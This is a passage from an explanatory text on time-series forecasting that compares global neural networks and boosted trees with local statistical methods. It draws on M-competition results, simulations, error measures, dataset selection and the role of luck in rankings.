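A global model, which applies the same weights to every series, does not strictly need the series to be similar. Montero-Manso and Hyndman (2020) proved in *Principles and Algorithms for Forecasting Groups of Time Series* that for any set of series and any automatic local method, a single function exists that gives exactly the same forecasts as the local method.

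The proof is to list every history in the set beside the local method's forecast for it. A function that looks up histories in this list is a global model that gives the same forecasts. This works because an automatic local method is a fixed recipe for turning a history into a forecast, so identical histories always get identical forecasts. In other prediction problems, the same input can need different outputs. If a shop wants to predict both ice-cream and umbrella sales from the temperature alone, no single function can give both answers for the same temperature.

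The proof does not show how to find a good global function by training. It also assumes that the function receives the whole history. If two series match over the last 12 months but differ before that, local models may forecast them differently, but a global model with a 12-month window must give both the same forecast. Global models therefore tend to need longer windows than local ones.

The second part of the argument concerns overfitting. Suppose there are $K$ independent series with $n$ values each, and errors are scaled to lie between 0 and 1. If a method chooses from $M$ possible ways of forecasting the whole set, then with probability at least $1-\delta$,

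$$E_{\text{new}} < E_{\text{past}} + \sqrt{\frac{\log M + \log (2/\delta)}{2nK}} ,$$

where $E_{\text{past}}$ is the average error on the histories and $E_{\text{new}}$ is the expected error on new data. The square root is an allowance for overfitting. A computer stores each parameter as one of about $2^{64}$ numbers, so $\log M$ is roughly 44 times the total number of parameters. The allowance thus depends on how many parameters there are for each observed value.

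A network with 10,000 weights has 120 values to learn from when trained on one monthly series of 120 values, and 120,000 when trained on 1,000 such series. Local models with four parameters each have 4,000 parameters in total for 1,000 series, and 10,000, as many as the network, for 2,500 series. The table shows the allowance in each case, leaving out the small term in $\delta$.

| Series | Local parameters in total | Network weights | Allowance, local | Allowance, network |
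|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 10,000 | 0.86 | 43 |
| 1,000 | 4,000 | 10,000 | 0.86 | 1.36 |
| 2,500 | 10,000 | 10,000 | 0.86 | 0.86 |
| 48,000 | 192,000 | 10,000 | 0.86 | 0.20 |

No error can exceed 1, so an allowance above 1 guarantees nothing, and one of 0.86 guarantees very little. The bound covers the worst case, so it is more useful for comparing methods than for predicting their errors, and the real crossover could come well before or after 2,500 series. Neighbouring months also resemble each other, so 120 monthly values carry less information than 120 independent ones. The assumption that the series are independent is doubtful too, because many economic series move together.

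### Global models on real series

Montero-Manso and Hyndman tested the theory with deliberately simple models. They fitted one linear autoregressive model by ordinary least squares to all 617 monthly series from the 1982 competition. With the last 25 months as inputs, this model had a lower MASE than automatic ARIMA, ETS and Theta. It had 25 parameters, while the ARIMA models together had about 1,600.

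Extending the linear model's window from 12 to 13 months cut the error by almost 30%. Thirteen months is the shortest window with which a linear model can repeat last year's change from November to December, for example. Montero-Manso and Hyndman measured the error at every window length on a holdout that had been public for decades, so a forecaster in 1982 would not have known to choose 25 months. On the full set of M3's monthly series, the linear model was clearly worse than the local methods, and a global deep network only came close to them.

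Global training, in which one model learns from many series, seems to have helped neural networks mainly by reducing overfitting. In the 2018 retest by Makridakis and colleagues, networks trained on one series at a time fitted the past more closely than the statistical methods but forecast worse. On the M1, M3, M4 and tourism data, global models fitted the past less closely than statistical methods applied to each series separately, but lost less accuracy on new values. This is evidence against the common explanation that networks succeed by detecting complicated patterns that exponential smoothing misses, which would imply a closer fit to the past.

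Another experiment suggests that similarity between series matters less than forecasters had thought. Montero-Manso and Hyndman divided M4's 48,000 monthly series at random into ten groups and fitted a separate linear model to each group. The ten models were more accurate than a single linear model fitted to all the series, and more accurate than the local methods. The series within a random group are no more alike than those in the full collection, so the gain must have come from having ten times as many parameters as the single model, which was too simple for so many series.

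Very mixed data can still cause trouble. When they put all 100,000 M4 series into one set, from yearly to hourly, and forecast one step ahead from the last 12 values, the results were:

| Method | MASE |
|---|---|
| Global network, given the frequency and other features | 0.760 |
| ARIMA, one per series | 0.762 |
| One network per frequency | 0.763 |
| ETS, one per series | 0.764 |
| Theta, one per series | 0.775 |
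| Global network | 0.815 |
| Global linear model | 0.928 |

The plain global network was less accurate than all three local methods. Giving it the frequency and other features of each series made it as accurate as ARIMA.

### Simulated series

Real collections of time series differ in many ways at once, so Hewamalage, Bergmeir and Bandara (2020), in *Global Models for Time Series Forecasting*, simulated series from known equations and varied their length, number and similarity. The table shows the sMAPE for series from an autoregressive process with three past values. The first column is for one long series, and the second is for the same data cut into short series. In the last column, every series has its own coefficients.

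| Method | One long series | Cut into series of 18 values | Series of 180 values | Different coefficients |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Local model, 3 past values | 17.5% | 19.5% | 21.2% | 20.0% |
| Local model, 10 past values | 17.6% | 32.9% | 21.6% | 20.3% |
| Global linear model | – | 17.7% | 21.1% | 21.7% |
| Recurrent network | 18.0% | 18.1% | 21.2% | 20.9% |
| LightGBM | 19.3% | 19.3% | 21.7% | 21.9% |

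Splitting the data hardly affected the network or LightGBM, but it made the local models less accurate, especially the one with more coefficients to estimate. With 180 values per series, the local model was almost as accurate as the global linear one. When each series had its own coefficients and enough data, the local models performed best.

For a process that switches between linear rules when the series crosses a threshold, however, LightGBM (25.8%) and the recurrent network (25.9%) beat the local linear model (27.2%), even with different coefficients in every series. They also beat a local model of the correct form (29.1%), which had too little data to estimate its coefficients well.

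### Recurrent networks without covariates

The same three researchers, Hewamalage, Bergmeir and Bandara, had earlier tested ordinary recurrent networks on six real datasets, without covariates, in *Recurrent Neural Networks for Time Series Forecasting* (2019). They also fitted linear regressions to each series separately and to all the series together, which helps to separate the effect of global training from that of using a network. Both regressions penalise large coefficients. The CIF data come from a 2016 contest with 72 monthly series, and the Wikipedia data cover 997 pages. The figures are sMAPE.

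| Method | CIF | Wikipedia | M3 monthly | NN5 | Tourism monthly | M4 monthly |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ETS | 11.9% | 53.5% | 14.1% | 21.6% | 19.0% | 13.5% |
| ARIMA | 11.7% | 48.0% | 14.3% | 25.9% | 19.7% | 13.1% |
| Regression per series | 11.6% | 54.6% | 14.7% | 22.7% | 21.1% | 13.7% |
| Global regression | 12.9% | 47.5% | 14.4% | 22.4% | 21.1% | 13.8% |
| Recommended LSTM | 10.4% | 47.1% | 14.4% | 21.6% | 21.1% | 14.1% |
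| Best network in hindsight | 10.2% | 45.6% | 14.1% | 21.5% | 19.4% | 13.4% |

Global training greatly improved the regression on Wikipedia, helped slightly on M3 and NN5, and made it worse on CIF. The networks were significantly better than both ETS and ARIMA only on Wikipedia. On M4's monthly data, ARIMA beat every network, even though Smyl's hybrid and N-BEATS did very well on the same 48,000 series.

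Training on many series is not enough by itself. In *Investigating the accuracy of cross-learning time series forecasting methods*, Semenoglou, Spiliotis and colleagues (2021) trained networks across M4's monthly series and found the approach promising, provided the forecaster has a suitable way to extract information from such a large and varied collection. In M5, training across series barely improved the organisers' basic network, which used neither prices nor dates.

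Global training seems close to necessary for short series. Networks fitted to one short series at a time lost in M3, the 2018 retest and M4. The main exception is the 1996 study by Hill and colleagues, which was not a blind test.

### Longer series and covariates

Longer series also help a flexible model, as Cerqueira and colleagues' experiment and M4's hourly results showed. But length can't explain the networks' success on yearly data. N-BEATS clearly beat the statistical methods on M4's yearly series, many of which are very short. Smyl's hybrid did worse than Naive 2 on the daily series, which are often much longer.

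Covariates explain much of the success of machine learning in retail contests such as Rossmann and Favorita. Statistical methods can use covariates too, but the best M5 benchmark used none, so part of the winner's lead came from the extra data. But networks won on Wikipedia and M4 data without useful covariates, and statistical methods won the first Walmart contest even though many covariates were available.

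### Seasonal adjustment, averaging and the training loss

Smyl argued that networks are bad at learning seasonal patterns, and built exponential smoothing into his M4 hybrid partly for this reason. Hewamalage and colleagues tested the claim by training their recurrent networks with and without prior seasonal adjustment. For the recommended LSTM, leaving out the adjustment raised the error from 14.4% to 18.0% on M3 and from 14.1% to 17.7% on M4. Leaving it out lowered the error slightly on the Wikipedia series, where seasonal patterns are weak. On NN5, the error rose only from 21.5% to 22.7% when the network had a long input window. All the NN5 series cover the same dates and have nearly the same weekly pattern, so one network can learn the pattern from all of them.

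N-BEATS learned seasonal patterns from long input windows and thousands of series, without seasonal adjustment. Montero-Manso and Hyndman suspect that earlier networks failed because they were too simple or their input windows were too short. Built-in exponential smoothing probably helped Smyl's network on monthly data, but a large enough network trained across many series doesn't need built-in smoothing.

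Averaging contributed to nearly every winning entry, but it also helped statistical methods, such as the median of four programs in M4. Petropoulos and colleagues note that averaging works best when the methods' errors are not closely correlated. This may be why it helped the varied deep networks in the 2022 follow-up by Makridakis and colleagues much more than the identical perceptrons in the 2018 retest. A neural network can beat ordinary statistical programs without averaging, as the LSTM that Wolff and colleagues tested on M4 did against ETS and ARIMA.

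Suilin and the N-BEATS team also trained their networks on a loss close to the contest's score. The follow-up study's test with Holt's method showed that the choice of loss can matter, but the loss does not have to match the score exactly. The linear model with 25 parameters minimised squared errors and still beat the local methods on MASE, which uses absolute errors.

Rescaling the data has a similar effect to changing the loss, because it changes how much each series counts in training. When Montero-Manso and Hyndman put all series on a common scale before training a deep network, its MASE fell by 5% on average across datasets, but its average error in the original units rose by 2%. When they also gave the network the original scale as an input, MASE stayed lower and the error in the original units no longer rose.

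### Software and skill

Better software and faster machines made large networks practical. The follow-up study's deep ensemble needed too much computing to have been a realistic entry in M3. But even with newer software, M4's two basic networks were less accurate than Naive 2. Forecasters in 1982 already had least squares, the method that later beat ARIMA on that year's monthly competition series, but they fitted their models to one series at a time.

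Skill is harder to measure. Smyl won the CIF contest in 2016, two years before M4, with LSTM networks trained across its series. The contest had only 72 series, which is little data for global training, so his win suggests that design and experience also mattered. In M5, most teams failed to beat exponential smoothing even though they had access to the same programs as the winner.

*Understanding machine learning-based forecasting methods* (Bojer, 2022) proposes a way to find out what makes an entry successful. It divides a method into 13 components in five areas: cleaning the data, constructing the training set, training and validating the model, combining forecasts, and adjusting the results. The model is only one of the 13 components, which also include the choice of inputs, the rescaling of the target, and the method for forecasting several steps ahead.

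Bojer used this list to compare the first- and third-placed entries in M5's uncertainty contest. The winners used LightGBM and the third-placed team used an LSTM, but the entries differed in almost everything else too. The winners left holiday months out of the training data and trained a separate model for each quantile and level of aggregation. The third-placed team gave extra weight to the two most recent years and had its network predict the parameters of a probability distribution. Other entrants used LightGBM or neural networks with widely varying success, so Bojer thinks the choice between the two probably does not explain the difference in accuracy.

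He recommends ablation tests to find the real causes. These tests remove or replace one component at a time and measure the change in accuracy. Armstrong asked for much the same thing after M3. Researchers have tested few winning entries this way, so estimates of each component's contribution remain rough.

The choice of settings can affect a comparison between networks. Lara-Benítez, Carranza-García and Riquelme (2021), in *An Experimental Review on Deep Learning Architectures for Time Series Forecasting*, trained more than 38,000 networks of seven types on 12 datasets. LSTMs produced the most accurate forecasts. Convolutional networks were about as accurate, and their results varied less with the settings, which makes them a safer choice for someone who can't run a long search for good settings.

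### Why boosted trees improved too

The theory of global models is not specific to neural networks. Boosted trees also have too little data when fitted to one short series, and pooling the series helps them in the same way. In simulations by Hewamalage and colleagues, LightGBM was the most accurate method on similar short series from one chaotic process, with an sMAPE of 0.9%, compared with 1.5% for the recurrent network, 7.1% for the global linear model and 9.2% for the local linear model.

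Trees were less accurate than the global linear model on simple data, both on similar series from the three-value autoregressive process and on M3's monthly series, where Montero-Manso and Hyndman used them without tuning. They did best in contests with covariates, where a few splits can represent a rule such as "a promotion raises sales, except on days when the store is closed".

Trees also train quickly. On one simulated dataset, LightGBM took 10 seconds and the recurrent network took three hours. Kaggle entrants could therefore try hundreds of combinations of inputs, as Jacobusse did for Rossmann, which probably contributed to the trees' success there. Both trees and networks improved, which is further evidence that global training and good inputs mattered more than the kind of model.

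### When each family tends to win

Exponential smoothing, ARIMA and their averages tend to win or draw level under these conditions:

- The forecaster has only a few short series and no related ones to train on.
- Each series follows its own fairly simple pattern and is long enough to estimate it.
- The collection mixes very different series, and the global model has no information about what kind each one is.
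- Only the next few steps matter.
- Nobody has the time or experience to tune a network. On NN5, choosing settings and training took Hewamalage and colleagues 14 hours, compared with 53 seconds for ETS, and reduced the error by less than 0.1 percentage points.

Global networks and boosted trees tend to win under these:

- There are thousands of series, each too short to support a flexible model of its own.
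- Promotions, holidays or other covariates known in advance strongly affect the outcome. Boosted trees are often the easiest place to start.
- The patterns are clearly nonlinear, and there is enough data to learn them.
- The horizon is long, and the forecaster can train the model on the whole of it.
- The forecaster can average several different kinds of model.

None of these conditions has a sharp threshold. The LSTM networks had the lowest error on CIF's 72 series but lost to ARIMA on M4's 48,000 monthly series. Pretrained models also weaken the first condition for statistical methods, since some did well on short histories in Ebrahim and El-Kotory's M4 test.

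## How the choice of series and the rules affect who wins

Exponential smoothing and global networks do best under different conditions, so the organisers' choice of series affects which family wins, as do their choices of error measure, weights and test period.

### The series in M3 and M4

M3 and M4 both excluded very short series so that entrants would have enough data to fit a model. Monthly series needed at least 48 values in M3 and 42 in M4, so monthly sales of a product launched only two years earlier would not have qualified for either contest. M4 also excluded series with gaps in sales, so it provides no evidence about forecasting slow-selling products.

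In the International Institute of Forecasters' breakdown of M3, population statistics make up 245 of the 645 yearly series, or 38%. In M4 they made up under 5% of the yearly series. Populations usually change slowly and smoothly, so results on yearly data from the two contests are not directly comparable.

Agathangelou and colleagues report that M4's series were drawn at random from a database of 900,000 on 28 December 2017, four days before the contest began. This makes M4 a fair sample of the database, but the database contains only series that someone has collected, and companies rarely publish their sales.

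The mix of frequencies mattered most for the ranking. Only 414 of M4's 100,000 series were hourly. Hong (2020), in *Forecasting with High Frequency Data*, noted that the teams' rankings differed considerably between frequencies, for prediction intervals as well as single-number forecasts. One can see the effect by averaging the OWAs that Löning and Király list for each frequency in two ways:

| Method | Weighted by number of series | All six frequencies weighted equally |
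|---|---|---|
| Smyl | 0.833 | 0.800 |
| FFORMA | 0.847 | 0.801 |
| Theta with Box-Cox | 0.876 | 0.924 |
| Comb | 0.914 | 1.017 |
| Trotta (best pure machine learning) | 0.926 | 0.907 |
| Random forest, one per series | 0.994 | 0.927 |

If each frequency gets equal weight, Smyl's lead over FFORMA almost disappears, and Trotta's network beats both Theta with Box-Cox and Comb. The organisers' finding that no pure machine-learning entry beat Comb therefore depended on how few hourly series they had. Equal weights would be no fairer, because 359 weekly series would then count as much as 48,000 monthly ones. A company that forecasts monthly sales should look at the monthly results, and an electricity company at the hourly ones.

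### Whether the data resemble forecasting in practice

If competition series are unusual, forecasters may have spent years adapting their methods to an unrepresentative sample. In *Are forecasting competitions data representative of the reality* (2020), Evangelos Spiliotis, one of M4's organisers, and his colleagues compared the features of M4's series with those of older datasets that researchers often use as benchmarks. They concluded that many of these benchmarks may not represent real-world series.

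However, they took M4 itself as "proportionate to the real world", so their comparison can show that an older dataset differs from M4 but not that M4 is representative. Theodorou and colleagues avoided this problem for M5 by comparing its series with those of two other retailers.

In R-bloggers' *M4 Forecasting Competition* (2017), Hyndman wrote that authors had difficulty publishing a new method in the *International Journal of Forecasting* unless it could compete with M3's original entries. A method that did well only on other kinds of data would therefore have struggled to get published there. Hyndman wanted new competitions to examine new types of data or aspects of forecasting instead of repeating the old ones with more series.

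Fry and Brundage, two forecasters at Google, made a similar objection to M4. They compared it with Kaggle's Wikipedia contest, in which all the series were daily, and thought that forecasters there probably faced very different challenges. They did not consider the Wikipedia data representative either, but wanted future M competitions to include a wider variety of series. The results support their view, since neural networks dominated the Wikipedia contest but all six pure machine-learning entries in M4 lost to Comb. The contests also attracted different entrants, so the data may not explain the whole contrast.

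Forecasting experts also tend to attribute competition results to the data. For *Fathoming empirical forecasting competitions' winners*, Alroomi, Karamatzanis and colleagues (2022) invited 73 experts to take a survey, and 17 replied. When asked why machine learning had won M5, 60% mentioned the dataset, and 44% mentioned it when asked why every M competition had a different winner. These are opinions from a small group, and the same experts disagreed when asked directly whether machine learning succeeded in M5 because of the specific dataset.

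### Choosing datasets for a paper

Researchers who publish a new method choose their own test data, usually three to six datasets. In *Cherry-Picking in Time Series Forecasting*, Roque, Soares and colleagues (2024) measured how much this choice could distort the results. They ranked seven classical methods and six neural networks by sMAPE on benchmark data that included M3, M4, M5 and tourism series, then searched for the combinations of datasets that made each method look best.

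| Datasets chosen | Methods that could rank first | Methods that could rank in the top three |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 54% | 92% |
| 4 | 46% | 77% |
| 6 | – | 77% |

Six of the 13 methods could come first, depending on which four datasets were chosen. One was Informer, a transformer that ranked anywhere from first to last on individual datasets. Exponential smoothing (ETS) and NHITS, a successor to N-BEATS, shared the best median rank. ETS's rank varied less than NHITS's, although ETS came twelfth on one dataset.

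These percentages show how far a researcher could favor a method by choosing datasets selectively, not how often researchers do so. A researcher who picked four datasets before seeing any results would be much less likely to make a mediocre method look best. But Roque and colleagues point out that even an innocent choice of a few datasets can mislead. They estimate that testing on six datasets instead of three reduces by about 40% the risk of naming the wrong method as best.

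### Error measures, weights and test periods

Even with fixed data, the error measure can decide the winner. Suppose one series is steady at around 1,000, and a naive forecast has missed it by 10 on average. Another is erratic at around 100, and a naive forecast has missed it by 50. Two methods make these errors:

| | Error on steady series | Error on erratic series | Average percentage error | Average MASE |
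|---|---|---|---|---|
| Method A | 20 | 20 | 11% | 1.2 |
| Method B | 10 | 30 | 15.5% | 0.8 |

One method can win on percentage error and another on MASE, because percentage errors penalise misses on small values most heavily, while MASE penalises misses on series that used to be easy to forecast. In M4 the two measures gave mostly similar rankings. Ranked by the gains in sMAPE that Agathangelou and colleagues list, Jaganathan and Prakash would have come second instead of fourth, and Doornik, Castle and Hendry seventh instead of ninth. In NN3, by contrast, the echo state networks ranked third on sMAPE and eleventh on MASE.

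The accuracy measure also determines whether entrants should forecast the median, as under MASE, or the mean, as under the squared errors used in M5. The slow-selling product described earlier had median sales of zero and mean sales of four units a week. A chain with 1,000 such products sells about 4,000 units a week, but forecasts of the median add up to zero. Squared errors are therefore better for a retailer who needs totals. The choice matters less for most M3 and M4 series because their fluctuations are more symmetrical.

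The organisers must also decide how much each series counts. M4 gave every series the same weight within each error measure, so one firm's sales could count as much as a country's output. M5 weighted series by dollar sales. Without those weights, the exponential-smoothing benchmark had a better average rank than the runner-up.

M3, M4 and M5 each scored the final forecasts on a single test period per series. If a recession begins in that period, forecasts that continue an upward trend will fail on many series at once, and a method that forecasts little growth will look better than it usually is. Adding more series from the same period doesn't solve this. Makridakis, Spiliotis and colleagues (2023) point out in *The M6 forecasting competition* that M4 was partly protected because its series did not all cover the same dates. In M5, every series ended with the same 28 days.

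### Luck among many entrants

The winner of a large contest is usually lucky as well as good. Suppose 1,000 teams are equally good, and chance makes their scores vary with a standard deviation of 1% of the average error. If the variation follows a normal distribution and the teams' luck is independent, the probability that no team does better than average by more than $x$ standard deviations is

$$P(\text{best} \le x) = \Phi(x)^{N} ,$$

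where $N$ is the number of teams and $\Phi(x)$ is the probability that a single team stays within that limit. Setting the result to one half for 1,000 teams gives $\Phi(x) = 0.9993$ and $x = 3.2$. The best team will typically look about 3.2% better than average, although it is no better than the rest. With 49 teams, as in M4, the figure is 2.2%, and with 5,507, as in M5, it is 3.7%.

In practice, teams also differ in skill. If skill had a standard deviation of 1% too, the best of 1,000 teams would look about 4.5% better than average, but on average half of that lead would be luck and would tend to disappear in the next contest. Scoring the teams over several periods reduces the effect of luck. With 12 independent periods, the standard deviation due to chance falls from 1% to about 0.3%, and the best of 1,000 equally good teams looks only 0.9% better than average.

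Nobody knows the true standard deviation for M5, but the example helps show which gaps in its results luck could explain. Im's error was 1.5% lower than the runner-up's, a gap that luck could easily produce. It was 22.4% lower than the best benchmark's, which is far too large a gap to be luck. The calculation probably overstates the role of luck in M5 because many teams started from the same shared programs, so their errors were not independent.

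Alroomi and colleagues also interviewed seven leading forecasters, some of whom attributed part of Im's victory to luck. One said that in M5 "the first position is as good as the fifth position or the tenth". Luck affects published research in the same way, because a researcher who tries 50 network designs on a public holdout and reports the best one has effectively run a contest with 50 entrants.

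### Results split by condition

An average over thousands of series can also hide conditions in which a different method wins. Cerqueira, Roque and Soares (2025), in *ModelRadar*, compared 24 methods on 75,797 monthly and quarterly series from the 1982 competition, M3, M4 and the tourism data. They trained each network on all the series in a dataset at once, fitted the classical methods to one series at a time, and forecast one year ahead. They then split the sMAPE results by condition:

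| Condition | Most accurate methods |
|---|---|
| All forecasts | NHITS, then ETS |
| First step ahead | ETS and Theta |
| Last step ahead | NHITS |
| Series that fluctuate around a fixed level | Theta |
| Series whose level drifts | NHITS |
| Monthly series | NHITS, then a transformer |
| Quarterly series | NHITS, then ETS and Theta |
| The 10% of series that are hardest to forecast | Simple exponential smoothing, then ETS and Theta |

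NHITS also had the lowest error when each method was judged only on the 10% of series where it did worst. ETS did relatively poorly by this measure, but it tied with NHITS on a large share of the series if differences of less than 10% count as ties. This means that ETS usually came close to NHITS but sometimes failed badly.

The reversal by horizon is the most useful of these results, since a forecaster always knows the horizon in advance. It agrees with the M3 follow-up study, in which the deep ensemble lost to the statistical median in the first month and overtook it in the fourth. Cerqueira, Roque and Soares (2024) found the same reversal on 99,140 series, including yearly ones, in *Forecasting with Deep Learning*, an earlier version of the work. But about 95% of the series in each version came from M4, so the two versions do not independently confirm the result.

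The result for hard series is less useful. Cerqueira and colleagues counted a series as hard if the seasonal naive forecast had a large error in the test period, which nobody can know beforehand. This definition may also have helped simple exponential smoothing, because the seasonal naive forecast fails when last year's pattern doesn't repeat, and a method that ignores seasons has an advantage in those cases. The same caution applies to their finding that ETS and Theta beat NHITS on unusual values, which they defined as values far from the seasonal naive forecast.

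The study is not a fair test of ARIMA, because the researchers limited the program's search for a model to 20 steps to save computing time. ARIMA had the highest average error of the ten methods they examined in detail, higher than even the seasonal naive forecast.

### M6: stocks and funds

The sixth M competition used series that are close to unpredictable. Investors try to trade on any pattern they find in share prices, and their trading tends to remove it. Entrants worked with 50 US stocks and 50 exchange-traded funds, which are baskets of assets that trade like stocks. From March 2022 they submitted forecasts every four weeks for 12 rounds, and the organisers scored them as the real prices came in. The prizes totalled $300,000.

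Entrants did not have to forecast prices. They gave the probability that each asset's return would fall in the lowest fifth of the 100 returns, the second fifth, and so on up to the highest. The error measure was the ranked probability score, for which lower is better:

$$\text{RPS} = \frac{1}{5} \sum_{j=1}^{5} (Q_j - F_j)^2 .$$

Here $F_j$ is the forecast probability that the asset ends up in one of the lowest $j$ groups, and $Q_j$ is 1 if it does and 0 if it doesn't. The benchmark gave every group a probability of 20%, which scores 0.24 on an asset in either extreme group, 0.12 on one in the second or fourth, and 0.08 on one in the middle. Each group contains 20 assets, so the average is always 0.16. Giving a probability of 100% to one randomly chosen group for each asset would score 0.32 on average.

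Of the 163 teams that took part from the start, 38 (23.3%) beat the benchmark over the full year, all by less than 2.5%. The average team scored about 0.179, clearly worse than the benchmark. Makridakis and colleagues found that even the 38 teams were overconfident. When these teams gave an asset a high probability of ending up in a particular group, it did so less often than they had forecast.

Three of the 163 teams beat the benchmark in all 12 rounds. If every round were an independent coin toss, each team would have one chance in 4,096 of doing this, and on average 0.04 teams would succeed. So a few teams probably had some skill. They may have forecast volatility, which is easier to predict than the direction of prices. Suppose a volatile stock has a 30% chance of landing in each extreme group, 15% in each of the second and fourth, and 10% in the middle. A team that knows these odds expects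 a score of 0.183 on that stock, against 0.188 for the benchmark. This is a 2.7% improvement, even though the team can't predict whether the price will rise or fall.

The investment part of the contest shows how misleading a single four-week test period can be. Teams also submitted portfolios, and the organisers compared their risk-adjusted returns with those of an equal investment in all 100 assets. Of the teams with portfolios of their own, 22% beat this benchmark in the fourth round, 67% in the sixth, and 32% over the whole year.

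Forecasts were scored repeatedly, but only 26 of the 163 teams submitted new ones in every round, and 39 submitted only once. The organisers carried old submissions forward, so some of the poor scores came from outdated forecasts.

Neither family of methods clearly won the forecasting part. Among the top fifth of teams, 14 used machine learning, 12 used time-series methods, three relied on judgement and five didn't specify their method. Averaging helped again. Most of the 138 teams whose forecasts differed from the benchmark lost to it, but the average of all their forecasts beat it. When so little is predictable, even the best method can barely improve on equal probabilities, and a confident forecaster can easily do much worse.
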